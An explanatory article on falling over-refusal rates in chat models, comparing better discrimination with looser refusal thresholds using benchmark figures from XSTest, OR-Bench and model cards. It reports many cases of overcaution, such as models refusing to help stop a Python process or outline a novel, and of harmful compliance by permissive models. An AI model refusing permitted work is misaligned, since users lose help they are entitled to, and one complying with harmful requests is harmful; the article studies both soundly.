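# Why AI models refuse fewer harmless requests: better models or looser rules

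## What over-refusal is and how its causes can be told apart

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama decline some requests by design. Each developer has a policy, a set of rules on what its models may answer. The policy may be spread across a written document, training examples, and filters around the model. Over-refusal, or false refusal, happens when a model declines a request that the rules in force allow. The opposite error, harmful compliance, happens when a model answers a request that the rules forbid.

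*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) records that Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, warned a user about illegal drugs when asked where to buy a can of coke. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports that when a programmer wanted to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program, the model said it would not help to harm any living being, "including a Python process". Other cases are less silly, such as a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for. The shopkeeper has a good reason to ask, but a thief could use the same answer.

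Such refusals have become rarer. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models and found that newer ones mostly refused fewer harmless prompts than their predecessors, though newer versions of Google's Gemini refused more at the time. Anthropic had reported the first large fall when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, and OpenAI has announced several looser rules since 2025. These two events suggest different explanations for the fall, better models and looser rules. The difference matters because a model that understands its users better can refuse less without becoming less safe, while a looser rule usually makes a model somewhat less safe, which may or may not be an acceptable tradeoff.

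### How researchers measure it

The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that a model refuses. Models refuse very few everyday requests, so researchers test them with borderline prompts, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in wording or subject. The resulting rates are much higher than what ordinary users encounter, and are useful mainly for comparing models.

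XSTest is the older of the two tests that most studies use. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some prompts use a figure of speech ("killing time at the airport") or a word with a second, violent meaning. Others involve a violent act in a safe setting, such as building a weapon in Minecraft. The rest ask for the definition of a crime, a fact about a grim historical event, or private details of a fictional character. Röttger and colleagues also made small edits to the safe prompts to produce 200 unsafe ones, for example by changing "killing a Python process" to killing a person. The unsafe prompts help identify models that score well on the safe ones by answering everything.

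OR-Bench is far larger. Cui and colleagues had Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, write harmful requests in ten categories and then rewrite each one into five versions that should be harmless but still look suspicious. Three other models (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) voted on which versions were harmless. About 80,000 prompts passed, and Cui and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of these were harmful. They also added 600 toxic prompts for comparison.

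The version that most people quote is a subset of about 1,000 hard prompts, which the authors chose because several of the largest or newest models of the day refused them. As the authors acknowledge, this inflates the refusal rates of the models used in the selection, which gives later models an advantage in the comparison. XSTest, on the other hand, has become too easy. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six production models in August 2026 on prompts from ten public test sets and found the older over-refusal tests close to saturated, which means models already refuse so few of the prompts that the tests have little room to show a further fall.

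### Why refusals might fall

The case for better models starts from the mistakes that XSTest provokes, which Röttger and colleagues attribute to lexical overfitting. The model reacts to a word such as "killing" and misses the sentence around it. A model that reads intent and context better should stop making that mistake, without anyone having to accept more risk.

Looser rules are a simpler explanation. In policy relaxation, a developer deliberately allows requests that it used to refuse, or accepts more risk in doubtful cases. Developers have commercial reasons to do this, since refusals annoy customers. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) notes that the leading companies now compete openly on their false-refusal rates. Political pressure can also lead developers to relax their rules. Relaxation isn't necessarily wrong, since the old rules may have been too strict.

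A model can also refuse fewer harmless requests because its developer has improved its safety training, without changing the underlying model or the rules. Safety training comes after pretraining (the long first stage on general text) and teaches a model what to refuse and how. Llama 2 may be an example of a model whose safety training needed improvement. The version that Röttger and colleagues tested had 70 billion parameters, ten times as many as Mistral 7B, and was generally more capable, yet it refused far more safe prompts. They suspected that words like "killing" had appeared in its safety data almost only in harmful requests. If so, adding harmless examples with the same words would help, and so would training on pairs of similar prompts that call for opposite answers.

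They could not check this because Meta had not published the data. The comparison is also lopsided, because Mistral 7B, as first released, answered most of the unsafe prompts too. It still shows that size and general ability did not prevent over-refusal in 2023, but not that better data would have.

### A threshold model

A small piece of statistics makes the explanations easier to compare. Signal detection theory, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) traces to work by Green and colleagues in 1966, describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence passes some level. Suppose that a chat model gives every request a suspicion score and refuses when the score is above a threshold c. The scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, or N(0,1). The scores of harmful requests follow N(d,1). The distance d measures discrimination: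 how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones that look alike. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, then

over-refusal rate = 1 − Φ(c)

harmful compliance rate = Φ(c − d)

Nobody needs to believe that a chat model computes one such number. The model is a way to summarise two error rates.

| Case | d | c | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
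| Starting point | 2 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Better discrimination | 3 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Looser threshold | 2 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% |

Over-refusal falls from 15.9% to 6.7% whether the model gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or its refusal threshold merely loosens. The two cases differ only in the last column, which shows harmful compliance. A company that reports fewer false refusals without a figure for harmful compliance has therefore not shown why they fell.

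A better model makes fewer false refusals possible, but even then somebody has to decide how to use the improvement. If d rises to 3 and c stays at 1, over-refusal stays at 15.9% while harmful compliance drops to 2.3%, so all of the better discrimination goes into safety. If c moves to 2 as well, over-refusal drops to 2.3% while harmful compliance stays where it began.

Some of the literature avoids this by measuring the threshold from the midpoint between the two distributions. On that scale, the threshold starts at 0, stays at 0 with better discrimination, and rises to 0.5 in the loosened case. This matches the intuition that only the last developer became more permissive. Two people can disagree about whether a threshold "moved" because they measure it from different places.

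Inverting the formulas gives discrimination (d) and the threshold (c) from measured rates. With z as the inverse of Φ, d equals z(1 − harmful compliance) − z(over-refusal), and c equals −z(over-refusal). In tests by Röttger and colleagues, Mistral 7B without any safety instructions fully refused 0.8% of the safe prompts and 23.5% of the unsafe ones. With a protective system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation), it fully refused 9.6% and 87.5%. By these formulas, the threshold fell from about 2.4 to 1.3, and discrimination rose from about 1.7 to 2.5. The instructions mostly made the model more likely to refuse, and they may also have helped it tell the prompts apart. The evidence for better discrimination is shaky, since 0.8% of 250 prompts is only two prompts.

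Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, did the same thing on a much larger scale, giving 13 models 72 different system prompts while keeping the test requests fixed. In every model, the threshold was lower with prompts that stressed refusing than with prompts that stressed answering, on average 0.30 compared with 0.55, measured from the midpoint. Discrimination hardly changed with the type of prompt but ranged from 0.98 to 4.08 across models. Instructions therefore mainly move the threshold, while discrimination depends on the model. The ranking at the top is unreliable because Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest value, was tested on no more than 30 requests, as were the other two proprietary models. In a sample of responses from those three, a human rater also agreed with the automatic labels on only 69%.

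If models differed only in their thresholds for refusing, those that refuse a larger share of harmful prompts would always refuse a larger share of harmless ones too. Cui and colleagues found nearly this pattern across 32 models, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports 0.84 on newly generated prompts. But Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 open-weight models (r = −0.03).

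The results conflict less than they seem to. Al Hasan and Biswas count a harmless answer to a toxic prompt as safe, so a model can do well on their measure without refusing. Their sample also includes models that do badly on both harmless and toxic prompts. Airavata, a small model from India, refused 40.7% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones. The figures for Qwen 2.5 7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, were 0.8% and 0.2%. Changing the refusal threshold cannot turn one of these models into the other. Llama 3 8B (11.1% and 0.3%) and DeepSeek R1 7B (0.3% and 29.7%) look much more like two models that tell harmful prompts from harmless ones roughly equally well, but whose developers set different thresholds.

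### When the rules change, so do the right answers

The threshold model assumes that everyone knows which requests are harmless, but a policy change can alter which ones count as harmless. If a developer's rules forbid erotica, its model is correct to refuse to write it. If the developer then permits erotica and the model still refuses, the same reply is an over-refusal. A looser rule moves the threshold in doubtful cases and also reclassifies whole groups of requests from harmful to harmless.

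An invented example shows how much this can distort a comparison. A test contains 100 prompts that its makers consider harmless, and ten of them ask for erotica. The old model refuses those ten and ten others, so its over-refusal rate on the test is 20%. But the developer's own rules allowed only 90 of the prompts, and the model wrongly refused ten of those, or 11%. The developer then permits erotica and retrains the model, which still refuses the ten other prompts, or 10% by either count. Over-refusal has fallen by half on the test, but only from 11% to 10% under the rules in force at each date. If the old model stays online after the rule change, its rate under the rules in force rises from 11% to 20%, even though its answers are the same.

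Public tests keep their labels fixed, which makes refusal rates comparable over time, but the labels reflect the judgement of whoever made them. For OR-Bench, Cui and colleagues tried using Claude 3 Opus to help judge which prompts were harmless, but dropped it because its verdicts were too conservative and disagreed with the other judges too often. Stricter judges would have produced a different OR-Bench. XSTest has the same problem on a smaller scale. GPT-4 fully refused 52% of its questions about the private details of fictional characters, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledged that OpenAI might want the model to be very sensitive about privacy, even if that meant refusing such questions.

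Studies also differ in what they count as a refusal. A safe completion gives the permissible part of the help the user wanted and leaves out the rest. XSTest counts a reply that only suggests alternatives as a full refusal, but Gupta and Tanwisuth don't count a reply as a refusal if it declines and then offers a concrete alternative. If a developer taught its model to decline and offer a concrete alternative, its refusal rate would fall under Gupta and Tanwisuth's scoring but perhaps not under XSTest's.

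### Dividing a fall between the model and the rules

The cleanest way to divide the credit would be to test an old and a new model under both the old and the new rules, with one fixed set of prompts. These over-refusal rates are invented:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 20% |
| New model | 18% | 6% |

The public normally sees two of the four cells, the old model under the old rules and the new model under the new ones. The refusal rate falls 24 points between them. If the model changes first, the rate drops from 30% to 18%, so the better model accounts for 12 points and the rules for the remaining 12. If the rules change first, the rate drops from 30% to 20%, so the rules account for 10 points and the better model for 14. The better model's share is therefore 12 or 14 points, depending on which change is counted first, and neither answer is more correct.

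The two-point difference arises because the new rules do more for the new model (12 points) than for the old one (10). One could split it evenly and credit 13 points to the model and 11 to the rules, but that split is arbitrary. In practice the difference could be much larger. A rule that says to answer whenever the context makes a good purpose plain might greatly reduce over-refusal in a model that can read the context, but it does little for one that can't. The developer might also have relaxed the rule only because the model had improved, in which case there is no single answer to which change caused the reduction.

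"New model" also covers two changes, since a new release usually has both a more capable base model and revised safety training. Separating their effects requires a third comparison, in which the developer retrains the same base model under the same rules.

Real evidence rarely fills all four cells. A fixed-policy comparison fills one column, because it tests models of different size or ability that the developer trained and the researchers judged under the same rules. Filling a row requires testing one model under two sets of rules. This is easiest when the rules are outside the model, in the system prompt or in a safety classifier, which is a separate model that checks requests or answers and can block them. Classifiers also make it harder to know whether a refusal rate describes the model or the service around it. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models 141 prompts on protein design and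 found that 99.8% of the outright refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code. They took this as a sign that the service around the models explained the refusals better than the models themselves did. Jordan logged blocks by providers' classifiers separately because nothing said in the conversation could change them.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations do make different predictions, even where nobody has published the full table.

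| Explanation | Harmful compliance | Small and large models released together | An unchanged model after a rule change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable models | Level or lower, under the same rules | The large model over-refuses less than the small one | Refuses about as much as before |
| Looser rules | Higher, by the standard of the old rules | Both refuse less than their predecessors, by similar amounts | Refuses less once the new rules reach it |
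| Better safety training | Level or lower, under the same rules | Both improve, and size adds little | Refuses about as much as before, until the developer retrains it |

Harmful compliance can't show whether a model is more capable or better trained, because greater capability and better training both improve its ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Comparing models of different sizes from the same release helps, because they usually share their rules and much of their safety training. However, a developer may set stricter rules for its largest model because that model contains more dangerous knowledge, so it could refuse more requests even though it interprets them more accurately. The last column is also an imperfect guide, because rules learned in training stay in a model until someone retrains it, so publishing a new document may change nothing for months.

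Harmful compliance is the most useful measure for detecting looser rules, but also the least reliable. Al Hasan and Biswas had two judge models label every response. The judges agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (r = 0.99) but poorly on harmful compliance (r = 0.36). On a test of hate speech, one judge put Llama 3.1 8B's harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. A tenfold disagreement like that could hide the effect of a developer noticeably loosening its rules.

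Easy test prompts can also hide a rise in harmful compliance. After criticism of Llama 2, Meta dropped the system prompt it had shipped with the model, which loosened the rules without changing the model itself. Röttger and colleagues tested both versions on XSTest. Full refusals of safe prompts fell from 38% to 14%. On the 200 unsafe prompts, full refusals fell only from 99.5% to 97.5%, the rest were partial refusals, and neither version fully complied with any prompt. By the prediction in the table, harmful compliance should have risen. It may well have risen on less blatant requests, but XSTest didn't include any.

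## From Claude 2.1 to Claude 3: three model sizes in one release

In March 2024 Anthropic announced three Claude models at once: Haiku, the smallest and cheapest; Sonnet, the middle one; and Opus, the largest. Models that a company releases together presumably follow the same rules, so comparing them comes close to holding policy fixed. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, the model card that describes the new models and their test results, reports that Claude 2.1 refused 35.1% of the harmless XSTest prompts and Opus refused 9%.

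The card shows the smaller models' results in a chart. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* (June 2024) gives the exact figures. Sonnet refused 36.6% and Haiku 33.1%, so neither did clearly better than Claude 2.1. The table below combines figures from both documents. A dash means their tables give no figure.

| | Claude 2.1 | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
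|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 35.1% | 33.1% | 36.6% | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Non-toxic WildChat prompts refused | – | 6.6% | 8.8% | 11.9% | 11.0% |
| Toxic WildChat prompts refused | – | 90.0% | 93.6% | 92.0% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension (QuALITY) | 82.8% | 79.4% | 84.9% | 89.2% | – |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | – | 33.3% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 59.4% |

The addendum gives 8.3% for Opus where the card has 9%, a difference too small to matter here.

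### The case for a more capable model

Anthropic's explanation was that Opus seemed to have a "qualitatively better understanding" that the prompts were harmless. The reading scores fit this. QuALITY tests reading of long stories with multiple-choice questions chosen so that people who skim get them wrong. Claude 2.1, Haiku and Sonnet scored within six points of one another on QuALITY, and their false-refusal rates on XSTest were within four points. Opus scored higher on QuALITY than all three and had a far lower false-refusal rate.

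Looser rules don't explain the XSTest results well. If Anthropic had relaxed its rules for the whole Claude 3 family, Haiku and Sonnet should have refused less than Claude 2.1, as Opus did. Opus also doesn't seem to answer more of everything, because it refused 92% of the toxic prompts in WildChat, about as many as Haiku and Sonnet did.

Refusals didn't fall steadily as ability rose, however. Sonnet beat Haiku on both reading and science but refused slightly more harmless prompts. That gap could be chance, since it comes to about seven of the roughly two hundred prompts Anthropic used. Still, Sonnet's extra ability clearly didn't reduce its refusals on this test, while Opus, the next model up, refused far fewer prompts. Either the skill that XSTest requires appears rather suddenly as models improve, or Opus differed from the other two in something besides ability.

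### Changes in training and rules

Anthropic also changed how it trained its models. Customers and users had complained about harmless requests that Claude 2.1 refused, and the company turned these requests into internal tests, which it used to make what it called targeted improvements to Claude 3. In one example from the model card, Claude 2.1 objects on ethical grounds to helping with a science fiction novel, while Opus outlines the book. Anthropic was certainly under commercial pressure, but it responded by fixing its model's mistakes and did not necessarily change what the model was allowed to answer.

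The improved training can't account for the XSTest result by itself. Anthropic described the improvements as applying to the Claude 3 family, so Haiku and Sonnet presumably received them, but their scores barely moved. If we treat these two as stand-ins for an old model with new training and new rules, training and rules explain almost none of the roughly 26-point fall, and the larger model explains nearly all of it.

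Size alone may not have been enough. Llama 2 70B was large and still over-refused badly, and Anthropic never published results for a model of Opus's size with Claude 2.1's safety training. Perhaps only Opus could apply what it learned in the new training from customers' complaints to the wordplay in XSTest, in which case neither change would have worked alone. Anthropic also didn't publish the safety data for each size, so it is only an assumption that all three models had the same training.

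The evidence on the rules is incomplete. Anthropic trained Claude on a constitution, a list of principles for its answers, and said that most of them were the ones it had published in May 2023, before Claude 2.1 came out. The one addition it described was a principle about being understanding of people with disabilities, which has little to do with refusals. A separate usage policy sets out what customers may do with Claude. In the card, a refusal is false when the model wrongly takes a prompt for a violation of that policy. Anthropic said it updated the policy regularly, so the text may have changed between the two releases. It's hard to see how a change would affect the XSTest results, though, because no plausible policy would forbid asking how to kill a Python process.

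There is a small sign that the threshold for refusing loosened, which can happen without any change to a written policy. In a separate comparison, raters tried to draw harmful answers out of pairs of models and picked the less harmful reply. Anthropic reported, without a margin of error, that Claude 2.1 won 55% of its comparisons with Opus. That edge is slight, and the comparison doesn't measure how often either model complies with harmful requests. Still, it suggests that the improvement over Claude 2.1 may have reduced safety somewhat.

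### Why WildChat points the other way

WildChat is a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT, so it is closer to everyday use than XSTest. Anthropic used both the toxic and the non-toxic prompts. The size ranking reverses on the non-toxic prompts, where Haiku refused 6.6%, Sonnet 8.8% and Opus 11.9%. Under the threshold model, discrimination is about 2.8 for Haiku, 2.9 for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus, with thresholds of 1.5, 1.4 and 1.2. Taken at face value, these figures make Opus the most cautious of the three and the worst at telling toxic prompts from non-toxic ones.

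This shouldn't be taken at face value, because many WildChat "refusals" have nothing to do with safety. In an informal check of 200 non-toxic English prompts, Claude declined to write fan fiction about copyrighted characters, while GPT-4o wrote it. Claude also asked for clarification where another model attempted the task. When some users asked which version of OpenAI's model they were talking to, the automatic grader could count Claude's reply that it was Claude as a refusal, and in other cases the grader was plainly wrong.

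Refusals over copyright aren't over-refusals if Anthropic's rules forbid the fan fiction. A more capable model might refuse more of these requests because it recognises more of the characters. Asking for clarification can also be good behaviour. The WildChat figures therefore don't refute the view that Opus understood harmless requests better, but they show that its advantage on XSTest didn't lead to a lower overall refusal rate in ordinary conversations.

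The WildChat results also offer some support for the training explanation. Anthropic reported that the Claude 3 models refused harmless WildChat prompts much less often than the Claude 2 models had. The whole family improved and the smallest model refused least, as one would expect from better training or looser rules but not from greater size. The targeted fixes may well have reduced refusals of the sort of request that customers complained about without helping the small models on XSTest.

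### Claude 3.5 Sonnet improves on both errors

Claude 3.5 Sonnet arrived three months after Claude 3. It was faster, cheaper and more capable than Opus, scoring 59.4% on the science questions against Opus's 50.4%. It refused 1.7% of the harmless XSTest prompts, or only three or four prompts. It also refused 96.4% of toxic WildChat prompts, up from 92.0% for Opus, and 11.0% of non-toxic ones, down slightly from 11.9%.

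A looser threshold alone can't produce this pattern. In the WildChat figures, the threshold stayed at about 1.2 while discrimination rose from 2.6 to 3.0. The raters who tried to elicit harmful answers also preferred the new model to Opus in 52% of comparisons.

This makes Claude 3.5 Sonnet stronger evidence than Opus against the looser-rules explanation, but weaker evidence about the effect of size. The earlier Sonnet had refused 36.6% of the XSTest prompts, while the next release in the same product tier refused few of them. Anthropic had changed both the model's general ability and its training, and the figures can't separate the effects of the two changes.

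### Large and small Claude models in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic later moved to its own set of benign requests on sensitive subjects. In August 2025 it reported over-refusal rates of 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Opus 4, with margins of error larger than the rates. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, considered the basic tests of both harmful and benign requests saturated by the time that model was released.

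Larger models didn't always refuse fewer benign requests. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of them in late 2025, while the smaller Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05%. Opus 4.5's false refusals were mostly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, possibly because the larger model had stricter rules on those topics.

By September 2026, the models were back in the expected order. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 compares several models on benign and harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. In the table, "API" means the model without a system prompt, and "claude.ai" means the same model with the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer site. A response counts as harmless if it doesn't help with the harm requested.

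| | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |

Sonnet 5, the smaller and cheaper model, over-refused most in both settings. Fable 5 did better than Sonnet 5 in all four columns, which suggests it is better at telling harmful requests from benign ones. The comparison with Opus 5 is less clear. Opus 5 refused fewer benign requests on claude.ai but also gave fewer harmless responses to harmful ones, so part of its advantage on benign requests may come from a looser threshold.

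A further fall in over-refusal can now mean little, as Fable 5.1 shows. Without a system prompt, it refused none of the benign requests, which was 0.01 points better than Fable 5, but its rate of harmless responses fell by more than two points. There was a similar gap with Opus 5, which Anthropic attributed mostly to questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 often refused the explicit request in these questions, then gave practical details meant to reduce harm. Anthropic grades such answers strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use.

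These rates can't be compared with those from 2024. Claude 2.1's 35.1% comes from XSTest, while Sonnet 5's 0.59% comes from a newer set of sensitive requests of a different kind. Anthropic also revises the newer set, and it warns that results for older models therefore differ from one system card to the next. By February 2026, Anthropic was also running harder, experimental benign-request tests on Sonnet 4.6, probably because the standard test had little left to measure.

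The published summaries for the 5.5 generation are mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes over-refusal as rare and harmless responses as slightly less frequent than with Opus 5. In coding tests, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but also refused malicious requests least often. Together, these coding results look like the effect of a looser threshold for refusal, regardless of the model's ability.

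The smaller 5.5 models have nearly caught up on false refusals. Anthropic (2026) tested Haiku 5.5 on 61 malicious coding requests and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, running each ten times. Haiku 5.5 helped with 98.9% of the permitted requests, up from 88.7% for Haiku 4.5, and refused 84.3% of the malicious ones, up from 66.6%. Both kinds of error fell, so the smallest model line also got better at telling malicious requests from permitted ones. A larger model could improve on Haiku 5.5 by at most about one point on the permitted requests. On the malicious ones, Sonnet 5.5 refused 85.2%, while Opus 5.5, the largest of the three, was the most permissive and refused 81.0%.

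Sonnet 5.5 refused political requests less often than Sonnet 5. But in about 4,100 simulated sessions, it dodged sensitive political and social questions, or answered them too cautiously, slightly more often than most recent Claude models. Many of those answers would not count as outright refusals.

The assumption that models of different sizes share the same rules is also weaker now than it was for Claude 3. Anthropic releases Opus 5.5 with broader biology safeguards than Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5, and these block some legitimate research along with dangerous work. A biologist could therefore get more refusals when using Opus 5.5 with its safeguards than when using a smaller Claude model, even if Opus 5.5 understands the request better. Tests of the models themselves leave out these safeguards.

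## Llama 3 and other families: one safety recipe at several sizes

The Claude 3 figures compare finished models, and Anthropic may have trained each size differently. Meta ran a more controlled experiment while developing Llama 3, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. It trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B) on different mixes of data, then measured how often they answered harmful requests and refused harmless ones. This is probably the most direct public test of whether a larger model refuses fewer harmless requests when the rules stay the same.

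### Meta's experiment with 8B and 70B models

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on the family, reports a violation rate (harmful compliance) and a false refusal rate (over-refusal). Meta wrote its own test prompts for both. Some were adversarial, such as a request for help hacking voting machines to favour a candidate. Others were borderline, such as asking how to "steal the spotlight" from a best friend.

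Meta varied the mix of data for supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns from example answers. Some examples teach the model to handle unsafe requests, and others teach it to be helpful. A larger share of safety examples should make the model more cautious, so it commits fewer violations but refuses more harmless requests. Meta plotted the violation rate against the rate of refusing harmless requests, with a point for each mix. The points for one model size should form a rough curve from permissive to cautious.

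The 70B Llama 3 models had a better tradeoff between unsafe answers and refusals of harmless requests than the 8B models. Meta concluded that larger models are "more capable of discerning between adversarial and borderline context". The 8B models also needed a higher proportion of safety data to be about as safe as the 70B models.

The threshold model shows why a better curve is evidence of better discrimination. In this invented example, discrimination (d) is 2 for the small model and 3 for the large one. Within each row, both models have the same threshold (c).

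| Threshold (c) | False refusals, both models | Violations, small model (d = 2) | Violations, large model (d = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 15.9% |

Changing the threshold moves a model to another row but leaves it in the same column. At a violation rate of 6.7%, the small model has a false refusal rate of 30.9%, while the large model's is only 6.7%. If Meta's 70B models had only been more permissive, their points would have been further along the same curve as the 8B models, with fewer false refusals and more violations.

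Meta's result also suggests why a small model might over-refuse without anyone intending it. The developer decides how many violations it can accept and adds safety data until the small model meets that limit. The small model then produces more false refusals than a large model would at the same level of safety. Something like this may have happened with Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet.

The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Meta published the chart without a table of the rates, and it acknowledged that outsiders can't reproduce its internal test results. Because the experiment covered only two model sizes, we also can't tell whether the advantage keeps growing beyond 70B. Changing the data mix may affect more than the refusal threshold, because safety examples also teach a model which requests are harmful.

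Meta tailored the safety data for its released models to each size, because size affected what the models learned. A test of the public 8B and 70B models therefore compares two training recipes as well as two sizes, even if Meta meant both models to follow the same policy. The experiment isolates the effect of size better than any test of the released models can.

### Earlier results from Anthropic

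Anthropic had found a similar effect of size two years earlier, though in a different kind of model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) studied preference models, which score a chat model's answers so that the chat model can learn to give answers that score highly. Crowdworkers compared pairs of answers to train these models. Some workers asked for ordinary help and chose the more helpful answer, while others tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one.

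A preference model trained only on the helpfulness data did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, and one trained only on the harmlessness data did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful answer. Bai and colleagues then trained models on mixtures of the two kinds of data, changing the proportions in steps of 10% and keeping the total at about 42,000 comparisons. The larger the model, the less its accuracy depended on the mixture.

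They also tried changing how much each kind of mistake counted in training:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

A higher λ gives more weight to harmlessness. When Bai and colleagues raised λ from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest scoring model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5% in the largest (52 billion). They suggested that larger models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones, so giving more weight to harmlessness reduces their accuracy on helpfulness less. These results measure the accuracy of scoring models, not how often a chat model refuses.

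Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to measuring discrimination between harmful and harmless requests. It shows that data can matter as much as size. Bai and colleagues built a detector that used a model's internal activity to judge how far a request lay from ordinary requests for help. They scored it by the chance that it would place a random harmful request further away than a random helpful one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector worked better with larger models and reached about 0.85 with the 52-billion-parameter one. Ten examples of harmful prompts raised that to 0.94. With ten examples, even the 13-million-parameter model reached 0.86, about the same as the model 4,000 times its size reached without examples. Borderline prompts would probably have been harder, since most ordinary requests for help look nothing like harmful ones.

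A large model could also over-refuse badly if its training encouraged it to. Early in the project, many of Anthropic's chat models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Scores for a 52-billion-parameter chat model suggested that training had pushed it too far towards harmlessness and not far enough towards helpfulness. Bai and colleagues thought this happened because a model can score well on harmful prompts just by saying it can't answer, which is easier to learn than being helpful. They partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

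A year later, Anthropic tested the effect of size again with larger models. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained preference models of 6.4B, 13B, 22B, 52B and 175B on identical data. The models had to give lower scores to answers in which an AI expressed traits such as a desire for power or for its own survival. On most of these traits, accuracy jumped somewhere between 52B and 175B rather than rising steadily with size.

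That jump makes it a little less puzzling that only the largest Claude 3 model did much better on XSTest, because the work by Kundu and colleagues shows that such a pattern can arise even when every size learns from the same data. But spotting an AI's stated desires is a different task from recognising a harmless request, so the similarity is only suggestive.

The extra size seems to have helped only with suitable training data. The jump appeared when a 6.4B model had written the answers used for training, but not when a 175B model had written them, and in that case no preference model became very accurate. Kundu and colleagues suspected that the smaller model's answers taught more because they were more varied.

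### Size and family in 21 open models

Al Hasan and Biswas audited how often 21 open models that people use refuse requests, which neither Meta's chart nor Anthropic's preference models show. They found that refusal behavior was more stable within families than across them, even when the models differed in generation or size. They concluded that the goals a developer sets for training after pretraining matter more than size.

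Models of similar size differ widely between families. On the harmless prompts of OR-Bench, Mistral 7B refused 0.04%, Gemma 2 9B from Google 7.9%, and Falcon 3 7B from the United Arab Emirates 9.5%. Falcon gave no harmful answers to the toxic prompts, while Mistral gave them to 13.8%. By comparison, results vary little between Qwen 2.5 models that differ tenfold in size, as the table shows. The table also includes results from ToxiGen, a set of about 250,000 machine-written statements about demographic groups, half of them toxic.

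| | OR-Bench over-refusal | OR-Bench harmful compliance | ToxiGen over-refusal | XSTest over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.38% | 0.00% | 6.62% | 9.78% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 17.08% | 4.22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.67% | 0.46% | 8.61% | 3.78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.26% | 4.36% | 1.99% | 0.67% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 0.85% | 4.30% | 3.24% | 2.44% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 2.91% | 0.33% | 2.67% | 3.11% |
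| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 3.32% | 0.44% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.17% | 0.00% | 2.58% | 0.44% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.32% | 0.00% | 3.43% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 0.93% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 0.13% | 15.69% | 0.64% | 0.00% |

The three Qwen 2.5 models offer the cleanest comparison of sizes because they belong to one release. The 7B model refused about 640 harmless OR-Bench prompts. The 32B model refused about 140, with no increase in harmful compliance. The 72B model refused nearly twice as many as the 32B, and its over-refusal on ToxiGen was also higher. Both increases are too large to be due to chance. Size seems to have helped up to a point, but Alibaba may also have adjusted its safety training to each size, as Meta did.

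The DeepSeek pair fits the capability explanation better. On OR-Bench, the 32B model's rates of over-refusal and harmful compliance were both about half those of the 7B model. In the threshold model, discrimination between harmful and harmless prompts rose from about 3.3 to 4.0. The 32B model still gave harmful answers to nearly one toxic prompt in six, so the larger size did not make up for DeepSeek's permissive training.

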